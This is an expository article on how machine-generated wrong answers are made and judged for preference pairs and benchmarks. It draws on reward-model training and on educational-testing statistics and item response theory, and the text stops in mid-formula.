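# Judging the quality of machine-generated wrong answers in preference and evaluation data

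## Where machine-written wrong answers come from and what they are for

A synthetic negative is a wrong answer that a machine generates to serve as the incorrect option in training or test data. Developers of large language models need many such answers because they train models on comparisons between a better and a worse response to the same question, and test models on questions with one correct answer and several incorrect ones. In early projects, people judged the responses by hand, which is slow and expensive. A language model, or a short program that edits text, can produce hundreds of thousands of wrong answers.

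Schools and examination boards have long needed wrong answers too. A multiple-choice item consists of a stem (the question), a key (the correct option) and one or more distractors (the wrong options), and researchers in educational testing have spent decades working out which distractors are useful. Much of what they know also applies to language models. The main complication is that developers also train models on wrong answers, and a model can learn unintended things from them.

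### Preference pairs and reward models

The best-known method of training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. In the second step, where wrong answers enter, they collect preference data and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the preferences. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

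Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, a chosen response labeled "better" and a rejected response labeled "worse". For the prompt "Which vitamin deficiency causes beriberi?" (beriberi is a disease of the nerves and heart), the chosen response might be "A deficiency of thiamine causes beriberi" and the rejected one "A deficiency of niacin causes beriberi". A reward model takes the prompt and a single response and returns a number. Training should make this number higher for the thiamine answer than for the niacin answer. The reward margin is the chosen response's number minus the rejected response's number.

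The usual training rule takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. It turns the margin m into a probability that the chosen response wins, using the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(m), and training lowers its average over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

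Suppose the reward model gives the thiamine answer 2.0 and the niacin answer 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.70 if they were swapped. The loss depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 2.0 on one prompt has no fixed meaning on another. The loss also flattens as the margin grows, so a wrong answer already scored far below the right one has almost no further effect on training. The slope has a magnitude of 0.82 at a margin of -1.5, 0.18 at 1.5, and 0.02 at 4.

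Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity that replaces the reward model's score as β times the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to the response divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. The reference is usually the same model before this stage of training, and the developer sets the constant β. The loss is again −log σ(m). With β at 0.1, if training has raised the log-probability of the thiamine answer by 5 and lowered that of the niacin answer by 10, the margin is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.20, as before.

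Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use pairs. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model writes several solutions to a question, and a verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier can be, for example, a program that compares the final answer with a reference. Training then makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, so every wrong answer in this method is a failed attempt to solve the question.

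### A pair as a two-option test item

A preference pair has all the parts of a multiple-choice item. The prompt is the stem, the chosen response is the key, and the rejected response is the only distractor. The reward model's answer is whichever response it scores higher. A reward model that scored at random would get half the pairs right.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses a format closer to a school examination. It has 1,865 prompts, and in five of its six parts each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the older RewardBench, which has two options per prompt. The extra wrong answers don't account for the whole drop, since Malik and colleagues also collected new prompts and chose harder subjects.

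The sixth part of the benchmark, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Examiners who write multiple-choice papers avoid such questions or make sure that only one option is right, but people who assemble preference data by machine often have no such assurance, so an answer labelled wrong may also be correct.

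The comparison with school tests is loose. A pupil reads all the options together and can eliminate some of them, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each response separately. An exam is also meant to measure the pupil, while a training pair changes the model. A distractor that hardly anyone picks, which test specialists call non-functioning, wastes space on an exam. In training data it may do more harm, because the model still learns to tell it from the right answer and may rely on cues that have nothing to do with the subject.

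### How to make a wrong answer

Different generators (models, prompts or editing rules) can produce very different wrong answers to the beriberi question. In each row below, the chosen response is "A deficiency of thiamine causes beriberi."

| How the rejected answer came about | Rejected answer | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A small model tried to answer | "Beriberi results from a lack of vitamin C, which keeps the gums and blood vessels healthy." | No |
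| A model followed an order to be wrong | "A deficiency of vitamin K causes beriberi, and eating plenty of salt cures it." | No |
| A program changed one word of the chosen answer | "A deficiency of niacin causes beriberi." | No |
| A program copied the answer to another question | "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | True, but no answer to this question |
| A small model tried to answer, and nobody checked | "A deficiency of vitamin B1 causes beriberi." | Yes: vitamin B1 is another name for thiamine |

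The most direct source of wrong answers is the model in training. Developers sample it several times on a question whose answer they know and keep its failures. This data is on-policy, meaning the model being trained produced it. *Q-Reflector* (2026) uses this method to train a model that judges an action in a graphical interface from images taken before and after it. Its developers sampled five responses per case. They put responses whose verdict matched a checked label in the chosen pool and those with the opposite verdict in the rejected pool, keeping at most two rejected responses per case. From 880 training cases they got 559 pairs. They dropped any case where either pool had no usable response, so the method yields nothing on questions the model always gets wrong, where training examples might be most useful. The check also covers only the verdict, so a chosen response can reach the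 right verdict through a bad explanation.

Getting wrong answers from a weaker model takes less work, because nobody has to know the right answer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a training set this way over 200,000 prompts for the Allen Institute for AI's family of open language models, described in *Olmo 3*. Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote every rejected one. They used pairs because training Olmo 3 simply to imitate more of the larger model's responses made it worse, while the same responses became useful again once each was paired with a poorer one. They argue that the difference in quality between the responses matters more than the quality of either. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of the approach, likewise pairs GPT-4's answers with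 weaker ones from LLaMA-13B.

In both datasets, the label records who wrote the response, and no one has established that the response is wrong. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses for topic and for mentions of other models' identities. They did not filter the rejected ones, since their intuition was that an incorrect response may still make a useful contrast. Some of the questions are easy, so some of the small model's answers will be right.

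Another approach is to ask a capable model for a bad answer. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) first have a model write a good response. They then show it that response with a list of qualities, such as coherence, accuracy and coverage for a summary, and tell it to pick a few and write a response that is worse in those respects. Their example uses a forum post about a family whose car broke down, and whom a police officer made use an expensive tow truck although they had already called AAA, the American motoring club. The good summary mentions the call to AAA and the bad one omits it. Shen and colleagues argue that deciding the label in advance leads to fewer labelling mistakes than writing two responses and asking a model which is better. They accept the drawback that responses written to order come from a different distribution than the model's ordinary responses. For part of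 *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues similarly tell models to make subtle factual errors, but they then have two language models judge each response and keep it as wrong only if both find it inaccurate.

A model can also produce a wrong answer by answering a different question well. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) asked a model to rewrite the user's instruction into one that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and then to answer the rewritten version well. The beriberi question might become a question about scurvy, and the rejected response would then be "A deficiency of vitamin C causes scurvy", which is true and well formed but doesn't answer the original question. Starting from 20,582 prompts, they used preference pairs built this way to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge other models' responses. Its RewardBench score rose from 75.4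 to 88.3 over five rounds, with no human preference labels.

Error injection makes a wrong answer by damaging a correct one. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attributed about 75% of the language model Qwen2-7B's errors in mathematics to small slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. They therefore had the model spoil individual steps in its own correct solutions by replacing, swapping or deleting something. Each edit changed only around ten tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the researchers discarded edits that strayed too far from the original. Training on such similar pairs with DPO can make the correct step less likely along with the wrong one, so they added a term to the loss to prevent this. After training, the instruction-tuned version of the model scored 59.9% on the MATH benchmark, up from 52.2%.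 The gain can't be attributed to the injected errors alone, because the training set also included pairs of complete right and wrong solutions sampled from the model.

Simple edits can produce wrong answers without a model. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, train reward models for image captions and produce many of their wrong captions by changing one word that describes colour, number, size or position. For example, in a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, they change "red" to "blue". A single processor core makes 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds.

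Borrowing takes even less work, because the wrong answer already exists. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut web texts about mathematics in two. The first part serves as the prompt, the true continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of all the other texts in the same training batch are rejected responses. A batch of 32 texts thus gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. Training on 11 million tokens of such text raised scores on *RewardBench 2* by up to 7.7 points on average. That gain came when the researchers allowed cuts in mid-sentence; when they cut only at sentence boundaries, it was 0.8 points. They attribute the difference to mid-sentence cutting leaving many neighbouring pieces of one document in the same batch, so that the wrong continuations are on the right subject and harder to rule out. The Danube answer in the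 table is also borrowed, but it is easy to rule out.

A borrowed answer, like an answer to a rewritten prompt, is usually a good response to some other prompt. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) raises the concern that a model trained on a coherent response only as the rejected answer may come to disfavour it even on prompts it fits, because the same parameters are used for all prompts. It proposes adding a second pair in which the response is the chosen answer to the prompt it fits.

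The remaining example, "vitamin B1", is a mislabelled negative, a response marked wrong that is in fact right or as good as the chosen one. Mislabelled negatives arise by accident when a small model gives the right answer, when a checking program searches for the word "thiamine" and doesn't find it, or when an editing program picks a replacement from a list of vitamins that includes the same substance under two names. The loss still falls when the reward model scores "thiamine" above "vitamin B1". Since the two answers are equally correct, the model can learn to do this only from something other than correctness.

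### What separates the two columns

In a preference dataset, the label on each pair of responses records which one is better but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, as a result, if a large share of the better responses are polite, a Bradley–Terry model may give politeness more weight on all prompts, including those where tone is irrelevant.

Li and colleagues derive the score that minimizes the loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from their two columns and the score can take any form. Up to a scale and a constant, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability as a chosen response and its probability as a rejected one. (The formula is not exact for pairs in which one response is an edit of the other.) Suppose 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses end with a full stop, and the full stop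 is independent of everything else in the response. The ideal score, measured as this log ratio, adds log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, for a full stop and subtracts log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, for a missing one. Adding the missing full stop to the end of a wrong answer would therefore raise its score by about 3 points, twice the margin between thiamine and niacin in the earlier example. Correctness affects the score by the same rule, with a weight that depends on how often the responses in each column are right.

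A feature of this sort is called a generator artifact. It shows how a response was produced but has no bearing on whether the response is right. A shortcut is an artifact or other surface cue that a trained model uses to decide. Artifacts can be found by examining the data, but showing that one has become a shortcut requires an experiment on the model. In one such experiment, Li and colleagues trained a reward model only on captions borrowed from other images. It got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse on a benchmark than the model they had started from.

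The wrong answers about beriberi differ from the chosen answer in several ways that a reward model could learn instead of the error itself. The small model's mistake is longer and adds an explanation. The answer written to order has a silly remark about salt. The Danube sentence is on a different subject from the question, so a model could reject it by checking for the word "beriberi". The niacin answer matches the chosen answer in length and style and differs by only one word, but if the editing program always inserts "niacin", that word itself becomes a sign of a rejected answer. A reward model that learned to mark it down would misjudge answers about pellagra, which a lack of niacin does cause.

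According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the choice of comparisons determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whether that feature is a fact about vitamins or a habit of the program that wrote the wrong answers.

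## What educational testing means by a good wrong answer

An examiner can judge a distractor by reading it before the exam or by counting who picked it afterwards, and test specialists have a different word for each result. A distractor is plausible if its writer expects it to attract people who don't know the right answer. In their work on vocabulary tests, *The features of plausible but incorrect options*, Ludewig and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard. They call a distractor plausible only if it represents a common misconception and test-takers need the knowledge under test to rule it out. For the question "Which vitamin deficiency causes beriberi?", niacin does fairly well by this standard because a student may remember only that the answer is a B vitamin, whereas table salt does badly because a student can reject it by knowing that salt isn't a vitamin.

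A distractor is called functioning for a particular group of test-takers if at least about 5% of them picked it and the weaker ones picked it more often than the stronger ones. The 5% figure is a convention. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* (DiBattista and Kurzawa, 2011) traces it to *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (Haladyna and Downing, 1993).

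Plausibility is therefore a writer's judgement, while functioning depends on which answers students choose. A plausible distractor can go unpicked because the class has learned the topic well. Similarly, *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery, 2025) reports that the measures researchers use for machine-made distractors sometimes don't match how the distractors perform in real exams.

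### The statistics of a single question

Suppose 20 students answer the beriberi question and 20 other questions. The table below groups the students by their answer to the beriberi question and lists how many of the other 20 each student got right.

| Option | Scores on the other 20 questions | Students | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiamine (key) | 18, 17, 17, 16, 15, 15, 14, 14, 13, 11 | 10 | 15 |
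| Niacin | 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Vitamin C | 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vitamin K | – | 0 | – |

Half the students chose thiamine, so the proportion correct is 0.50. In classical test theory, the traditional statistics of exams, this proportion is the difficulty index, even though a higher value means an easier question. Item response theory instead places difficulty on the scale of test-takers' ability. A distractor's selection rate is the share of students who picked it, which is 25% each for niacin and vitamin C and zero for vitamin K.

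To find out whether an option attracts strong or weak students, testers use the point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation between students' scores and a variable that equals 1 for those who picked the option and 0 for everyone else:

r = (M₁ − M) / S × √(p / (1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean score of the students who picked the option, M and S are the mean and standard deviation of all the students' scores, and p is the option's selection rate. The 20 students average 12, with a standard deviation of 4.53. For thiamine, r = 3/4.53 × √(0.5/0.5) = 0.66. This is the question's discrimination coefficient. DiBattista and Kurzawa report that most authors want it to be at least 0.20. The scores in the table leave out the beriberi question. ACER, the Australian Council for Educational Research, recommends this because a question that counts towards the total score is partly correlated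 with itself, especially on a short test.

The correlation between choosing a distractor and test score should be negative. For vitamin C it is −0.89. For niacin, r = 1/4.53 × √(0.25/0.75) = +0.13, so niacin fails by this measure. Yet the students who picked niacin scored two points lower, on average, than those who picked thiamine. The correlation is positive only because the formula also compares them with the much weaker students who picked vitamin C.

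Attali and Fraenkel (2000), in *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items*, argue that this usage is theoretically wrong and can lead testers to reject good questions. Their alternative compares the students who chose the distractor only with those who chose the key. Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, give the formula:

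r_DC = (M_D − M_DC) / S_DC × √(P_D / P_C)

M_D is the mean score of the students who chose the distractor. M_DC and S_DC are the mean and standard deviation for the students who chose either the distractor or the key, and P_D and P_C are the selection rates of the distractor and the key. The 15 students who chose niacin or thiamine average 14.33, with a standard deviation of 2.05, so niacin's corrected value is −1.33/2.05 × √(0.25/0.50) = −0.46. Vitamin C's is −0.92. Both distractors function, but vitamin K does not, and its correlation can't be calculated because nobody chose it.

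The correction makes a moderate difference on real exams. Testa and colleagues analysed 635 distractors from a university statistics exam and found that 68.5% functioned by the usual correlation and 73.2% by the corrected one. The correction makes no difference for a preference pair, because there is only one distractor and everyone who avoids it has picked the key.

These statistics can also reveal a correct answer that the examiner has marked wrong. If the options included vitamin B1, another name for thiamine, students who knew the subject would split between the two names, and the corrected correlation for vitamin B1 would be near zero. DiBattista and Kurzawa mention a second correct option as one possible reason stronger students sometimes do worse on a question than weaker ones. On one of the tests they studied, 8% of the questions had this pattern. Removing those questions would have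 raised scores by 4.4 percentage points for the top quarter of students and 1.3 points for the bottom quarter.

### How often human-written distractors fail

Experienced teachers write many distractors that don't work. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, analysed 514 four-option questions written by teachers on a nursing programme in Hong Kong. Ten percent of the distractors were never picked. All three distractors functioned in only 14% of the questions, and none functioned in 12%. DiBattista and Kurzawa got similar results from 1,198 questions on 16 tests at a Canadian university, with 45% of the 3,819 distractors flawed.

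The share of distractors that function varies a good deal between exams. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* (2023) reports 84% on a 200-question exam. Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2018), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, found only 38% on a medical licensing exam. The two failure columns in the table below overlap because a distractor can fail in both ways.

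| Study | Exam | Distractors | Picked by under 5% | Zero or positive correlation | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrant and colleagues | Nursing | 1,542 | 35.1% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| DiBattista and Kurzawa | Various university subjects | 3,819 | 37.3% | 16.5% | 54.8% |
| Testa and colleagues | Statistics | 635 | 25.4% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Raymond and colleagues | Medical licensing | 3,360 | 58.9% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
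| *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors* | 200-question paper | 600 | 7.7% | 11.0% | 84.2% |

The licensing exam has the most distractors that few people pick, but the fewest that attract strong candidates. Raymond and colleagues credit the examiners, who use reviews and trial runs to revise or delete questions with distractors that attract strong candidates.

A distractor that doesn't appeal more to weak students than to strong ones does more harm than one that few students pick. Among DiBattista and Kurzawa's four-option questions, the average discrimination coefficient was above 0.30 when every distractor had a negative correlation. It dropped sharply when one distractor didn't, and questions with more than one such distractor barely separated strong students from weak ones. Having one or two distractors that few students picked made almost no difference. This result is partly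 arithmetic, because each student picks exactly one option, so a distractor that attracts strong students takes them away from the correct answer. Tarrant and colleagues give a similar warning about their own finding that questions with more functioning distractors discriminate better.

### Why easy questions have idle distractors

The 5% rule can reject well-written distractors just because the question is easy. Suppose 82% of test-takers answer a five-option question correctly and the others divide evenly among the four distractors. Each distractor gets 4.5%, so none counts as functioning. Raymond and colleagues give this example and point out that if more than 90% of people answer correctly, at most one distractor can reach 5%, however well the examiner has written them. Licensing exams consist largely of easy questions because examiners expect most candidates to have mastered the material.

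One response is to lower the bar for everyone. Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, counted 2,948 distractors and found that 68% fell below 5% but only 32% fell below 1%. Raymond and colleagues instead let the threshold vary with the proportion correct, p_c:

threshold = 0.1 × (1 − p_c)

The threshold requires a distractor to attract at least a tenth of the people who get the question wrong. That equals the usual 5% of all test-takers when half answer correctly, 1% when 90% do, and 9% when only 10% do. This brings the test of functioning closer to plausibility, which concerns only people who don't know the answer.

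With the new threshold, the share of distractors on the licensing exam that too few people picked fell from 58.9% to 34.7%. Of the 840 questions, the number with no distractor above the threshold fell from 97 to 6. Easy questions therefore account for many, but not all, of the failures.

*Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* (Pan and Jiang, 2022) provides a check with very little sampling error, since 44,332 people answered its 19 questions. Of the 76 distractors, 32 were chosen by fewer than 5% of examinees, and 25 fell below the adjusted threshold. One question had three idle distractors out of four by either rule. The question wasn't too easy for them to be picked, since only 58% of examinees answered it correctly and the other 42% could have chosen them.

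The adjusted threshold doesn't help with preference pairs, because everyone who gets a pair wrong has picked its only distractor, so that distractor passes as soon as anyone makes a mistake. The fixed 5% rule can still identify pairs that almost every reward model gets right, but it can't show whether the rejected response is poorly made or the models know the subject. The same ambiguity affects exams, where a distractor that almost no one picks may be a sign of good teaching. A claim about whether a distractor functions is therefore incomplete without a description of the people or models that took the test.

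### How many wrong answers a question needs

Teachers who struggle to write three good distractors could write two. Michael Rodriguez recommended this in 2005 after a meta-analysis of 80 years of research. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his advice that a question should have "one correct option and two plausible distractors".

Ali, Carr and Ruit (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Scores Obtained on Multiple-Choice Questions*, summarise his results for five-option questions. Removing one non-functioning distractor made questions slightly easier, by 0.02 on the difficulty index, and lowered discrimination by 0.04. Removing two did not change average discrimination. Tarrant and colleagues cite a review in which going from four options to three made questions easier by 0.04 and raised discrimination by 0.03.

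A student who guesses blindly has a 25% chance of being right with four options and a 33% chance with three. But if one of the four options is obviously silly, the student is already guessing among three. Tarrant and colleagues simulated the loss of an option by randomly reassigning the students who had picked the least popular distractor to the remaining options. Mean scores rose by only 0.6% to 1.8%. They also cite an estimate that students can answer about 112 three-option questions in the time they need for 100 with four options.

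Raymond and colleagues are less convinced that three options are enough. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested schoolchildren, and only 7 of the 43 involved professional exams. By their adjusted threshold, 47% of the questions on the licensing exam had three or four distractors that enough people picked, which is a reason to keep a third distractor. In their simulation, reliability (how consistently a test ranks people, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell slightly, from 0.884 to 0.867 when they removed the two least popular distractors from each question, and to 0.855 when they removed two at random. The figure for random removal may be the better guide for someone writing new questions, who doesn't yet know which distractors people will ignore.

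The number of options matters less than how many of them a person without the relevant knowledge would seriously consider. The same is true of reward model benchmarks. If a prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, a model that can rule out two of the wrong ones by their style has a 50% chance of guessing the right answer.

### Distractors made from students' own mistakes

Item-writing guides advise teachers to base distractors on common student errors. Testa and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a standard deviation. Students may confuse it with the variance or the sum of squares, or mistake the number of distinct values for the number of observations, and each error gives a specific wrong number that can serve as a distractor. In their exam, an average of 77% of distractors functioned in questions that asked students to apply a method, compared with 65% in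 recall questions. They suggest that a problem with several steps gives the writer more errors to choose from, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for difficulty and other features of the questions.

Ali and colleagues collected mistakes directly by giving medical students a practice exam in neurohistology, the study of nervous tissue under the microscope. In each of four year groups, about half the students answered multiple-choice questions and the rest answered the same questions by filling in a blank. Students had consistently ignored 31 of the distractors. The researchers replaced these with common wrong answers from the fill-in version, dropped five other distractors that nobody chose, and gave the revised exam to the next two year groups.

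In the first four groups, between 22% and 27% of distractors reached the 5% mark. On the revised exam, the figure was 45% in one group and 27% in the other. Both groups answered the same questions, so the gap must come from the students or from chance. Ali and colleagues counted only how many students picked each distractor, and didn't check whether those students were the weaker ones.

Their other measure gives clearer support. If 60% of students can fill in the blank correctly and the remaining 40% guess among five options, then 60% + 40%/5 = 68% should get the multiple-choice version right. A higher figure suggests that the options helped students find the answer. In the first four groups, the multiple-choice scores were 7 or 8 percentage points above this prediction. In the one later group that took both versions, the gap was 3 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the exam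 had only 23 usable questions and didn't count towards students' marks, and because the revised version went to later year groups instead of a random half of the same group.

Students' fill-in errors are the human equivalent of on-policy wrong answers, since they come from people like those who will take the test. Without these errors, a writer can still choose distractors that share the obvious properties of the right answer. Ali and Ruit (2015), in *The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level*, describe a question asking which antioxidant the body makes from cysteine, an amino acid. The key was glutathione, and the distractors were carnitine, histamine, phosphocreatine and serotonin. Fewer than 5% of students picked each distractor. Of the five options, only glutathione is best known as an antioxidant, so a student could answer without knowing anything about cysteine. Ali and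 Ruit replaced the distractors with melatonin, uric acid, vitamin C and vitamin E, which are all antioxidants.

Ali and Ruit replaced or removed idle distractors in 11 questions like this, all with discrimination coefficients below 0.20. When the next year's students took the exam, six of the questions reached 0.20. Questions selected for poor statistics often improve by chance the next time, but none of the 23 comparable questions they left unchanged reached 0.20. The number of distractors above the 5% mark rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement didn't come from more distractors passing that mark.

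### Test-wiseness

Test-wiseness is the ability to gain marks from the form of a test, such as the wording of its options, without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. It is the human form of shortcut use. Ali and Ruit reproduce a US National Board of Medical Examiners list of flaws that reward test-wiseness. The examples in the table below are invented.

| Flaw | Example | What a test-wise student does |
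|---|---|---|
| Grammatical cue | The stem "To treat beriberi, a doctor should" has the options "give thiamine" and "citrus fruit" | Rejects "citrus fruit" because it doesn't complete the sentence |
| Logical cue | The options are "rises", "falls", "stays the same" and "turns blue" | Ignores "turns blue", since one of the other three must be true |
| Absolute term | "Beriberi always damages the heart" | Rejects it because few things always happen |
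| Long correct answer | "Thiamine, which the body needs to release energy from carbohydrates" appears beside "niacin" and "vitamin C" | Picks the longest option |
| Repeated word | The stem mentions nerves, and so does one option | Picks that option |
| Convergence | "Thiamine by injection", "thiamine by mouth", "niacin by injection", "vitamin C by drip" | Picks "thiamine by injection", which has most in common with the others |

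Item-writing rules forbid each of these flaws. Writers should make every option fit the stem grammatically, keep the options similar in length and detail, and avoid words such as "always" and "never". The convergence flaw arises when a writer produces distractors by changing one part of the right answer at a time. A program that edits single words does the same, and several edited copies of one answer would let a test-taker infer the original. An ordinary reward model can't use that cue, because it scores each response separately, but it can use length or absolute terms.

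Such cues appear regularly in weak questions. Sajjad, Iltaf and Khan (2020), in *Nonfunctional distractor analysis*, looked for writing flaws in questions with a low or moderate share of functioning distractors. They found linguistic cues at a rate of 10% and logical cues at 12.5%.

The National Board's list also includes flaws that make a question harder for no good reason, such as vague wording, needlessly complicated stems and "none of the above" as an option. Flaws can therefore raise or lower scores. Ali and Ruit cite one study in which 10–15% of the students who failed would have passed if the examiners had removed the flawed questions, and another in which removing them lowered the number who passed.

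They also corrected such flaws in 21 questions with poor statistics. Afterwards, 10 of the questions reached a discrimination coefficient of 0.20, which none had before. However, they had also rewritten 14 of them to test the use of knowledge instead of simple recall, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing cues and how much from asking better questions.

Classical item statistics can miss a cue that runs through an entire test, because they measure each student's ability by their score on the other questions. If the longest option is always correct, students who always pick it get full marks. Each question then seems to separate strong students from weak ones, and the distractors show the negative correlations they should. Discovering the problem requires evidence from outside the test, such as scores on a fill-in version or a trial in which people see the options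 without the question. A single prompt or program that produces every wrong answer in a dataset can easily repeat a cue this consistently, though a teacher who writes questions one at a time may not.

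## Difficulty and discrimination when the test-takers are models

The exam statistics described so far depend on who took the exam. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separates the properties of the questions from the ability of the test-takers. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. Researchers now apply it with language models and reward models as the test-takers, and benchmark questions and preference pairs as the exam questions.

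### The basic formulas

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley–Terry loss. When ability equals difficulty, a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. On an item with a difficulty of 1, the chance is 27% for a test-taker with an ability of 0 and 73% for one with an ability of 2.

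The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

When a is 3, the same two test-takers have chances of 5% and 95%, so a single answer is strong evidence of which of them gave it. When a is 0.3, their chances are 43% and 57%, so the item hardly separates them.

In both models the weakest test-takers have almost no chance of success, which is wrong for multiple-choice items because people can guess. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing floor, g:

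P = g + (1 − g) × σ(a(θ − b))

The guessing floor is usually about 0.25 for a question with four options and 0.5 for a preference pair. A judge whose ability equals a pair's difficulty therefore gets it right 75% of the time. A correct answer to a pair is weak evidence of ability, since half of all blind guesses are correct.

### A curve for every wrong option

These models only record whether an answer is right. In 1972 the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published the nominal response model, which gives every option its own curve. The probability of picking option k is

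P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ exp(aₕθ + cₕ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The intercept cₖ reflects how popular the option is in general. The slope aₖ reflects how closely picking it goes with ability, and *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (2024) uses it to rank the wrong answers on a physics test from worst to best.

Suppose the options for the beriberi question have slopes of 1 for thiamine, 0 for niacin and −1 for vitamin C, with intercepts of 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

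| Ability | Thiamine (key) | Niacin | Vitamin C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| −1 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 1 | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

As ability rises, an option becomes more popular as long as its slope is above the average slope of the options people at that ability pick. Vitamin C has the lowest slope, so its popularity only falls. Niacin first gains test-takers from vitamin C and then loses them to thiamine, peaking just below an ability of 0. A curve that peaks in the middle usually means that people with partial knowledge tend to pick that option.

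A flat curve means picking the option is unrelated to ability. If the curve is close to zero, hardly any test-takers pick the option. If it is higher, they may be picking the option by accident or because of its position in the list.

A wrong option whose curve keeps rising with ability is a reason to check the answer key. In Bock's model, the option with the largest slope becomes the most likely choice at high enough ability. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), which describes methods for ranking test-takers without an answer key, treats that option as the correct one. If the key marks a different option, the key may be wrong, the question may have two right answers, or the distractor may mislead people who know a lot.

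In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted an extended version of Bock's model to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. For one science question, whose answer is "the Sun", they found that models with partial knowledge tended to pick "Saturn". They call a distractor informative if it is the most likely answer at some level of ability, as vitamin C and niacin both are in the table. Many recent benchmarks have more than one such distractor per question. On average, recording which option a model picked gave about twice as much information about its ability as recording only whether it was right. Ranking the models from their wrong answers alone gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all the data.

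Bock's model needed changes to suit language models. Some language models favor option A whatever it contains, some spread their probability more evenly than others, and some default to a fixed response pattern when a question is too hard. The original formula has no terms for these differences, so it would count them as ability or as properties of the options.

### Preference pairs as items

A preference pair has only two options, and *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) points out that Bock's model reduces to the two-parameter model in that case. The rejected response's curve is the chosen response's curve turned upside down. It can be flat or rise, but it can't peak in the middle, so a single pair can't show that a wrong answer appeals to judges with partial knowledge. Detecting that appeal would require a prompt with several rejected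 responses, so that judges can choose among the wrong answers.

A rising curve for the rejected response means that stronger judges get the pair wrong more often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this to look for wrong labels. Their test-takers were 114 models, six of them reward models, and their items were 20,986 preference comparisons and multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. They set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items can't separate one model from another. For the rest they used a four-parameter model with a ceiling, d, on the success of even the strongest models:

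P = g + (d − g) × σ(a(θ − b))

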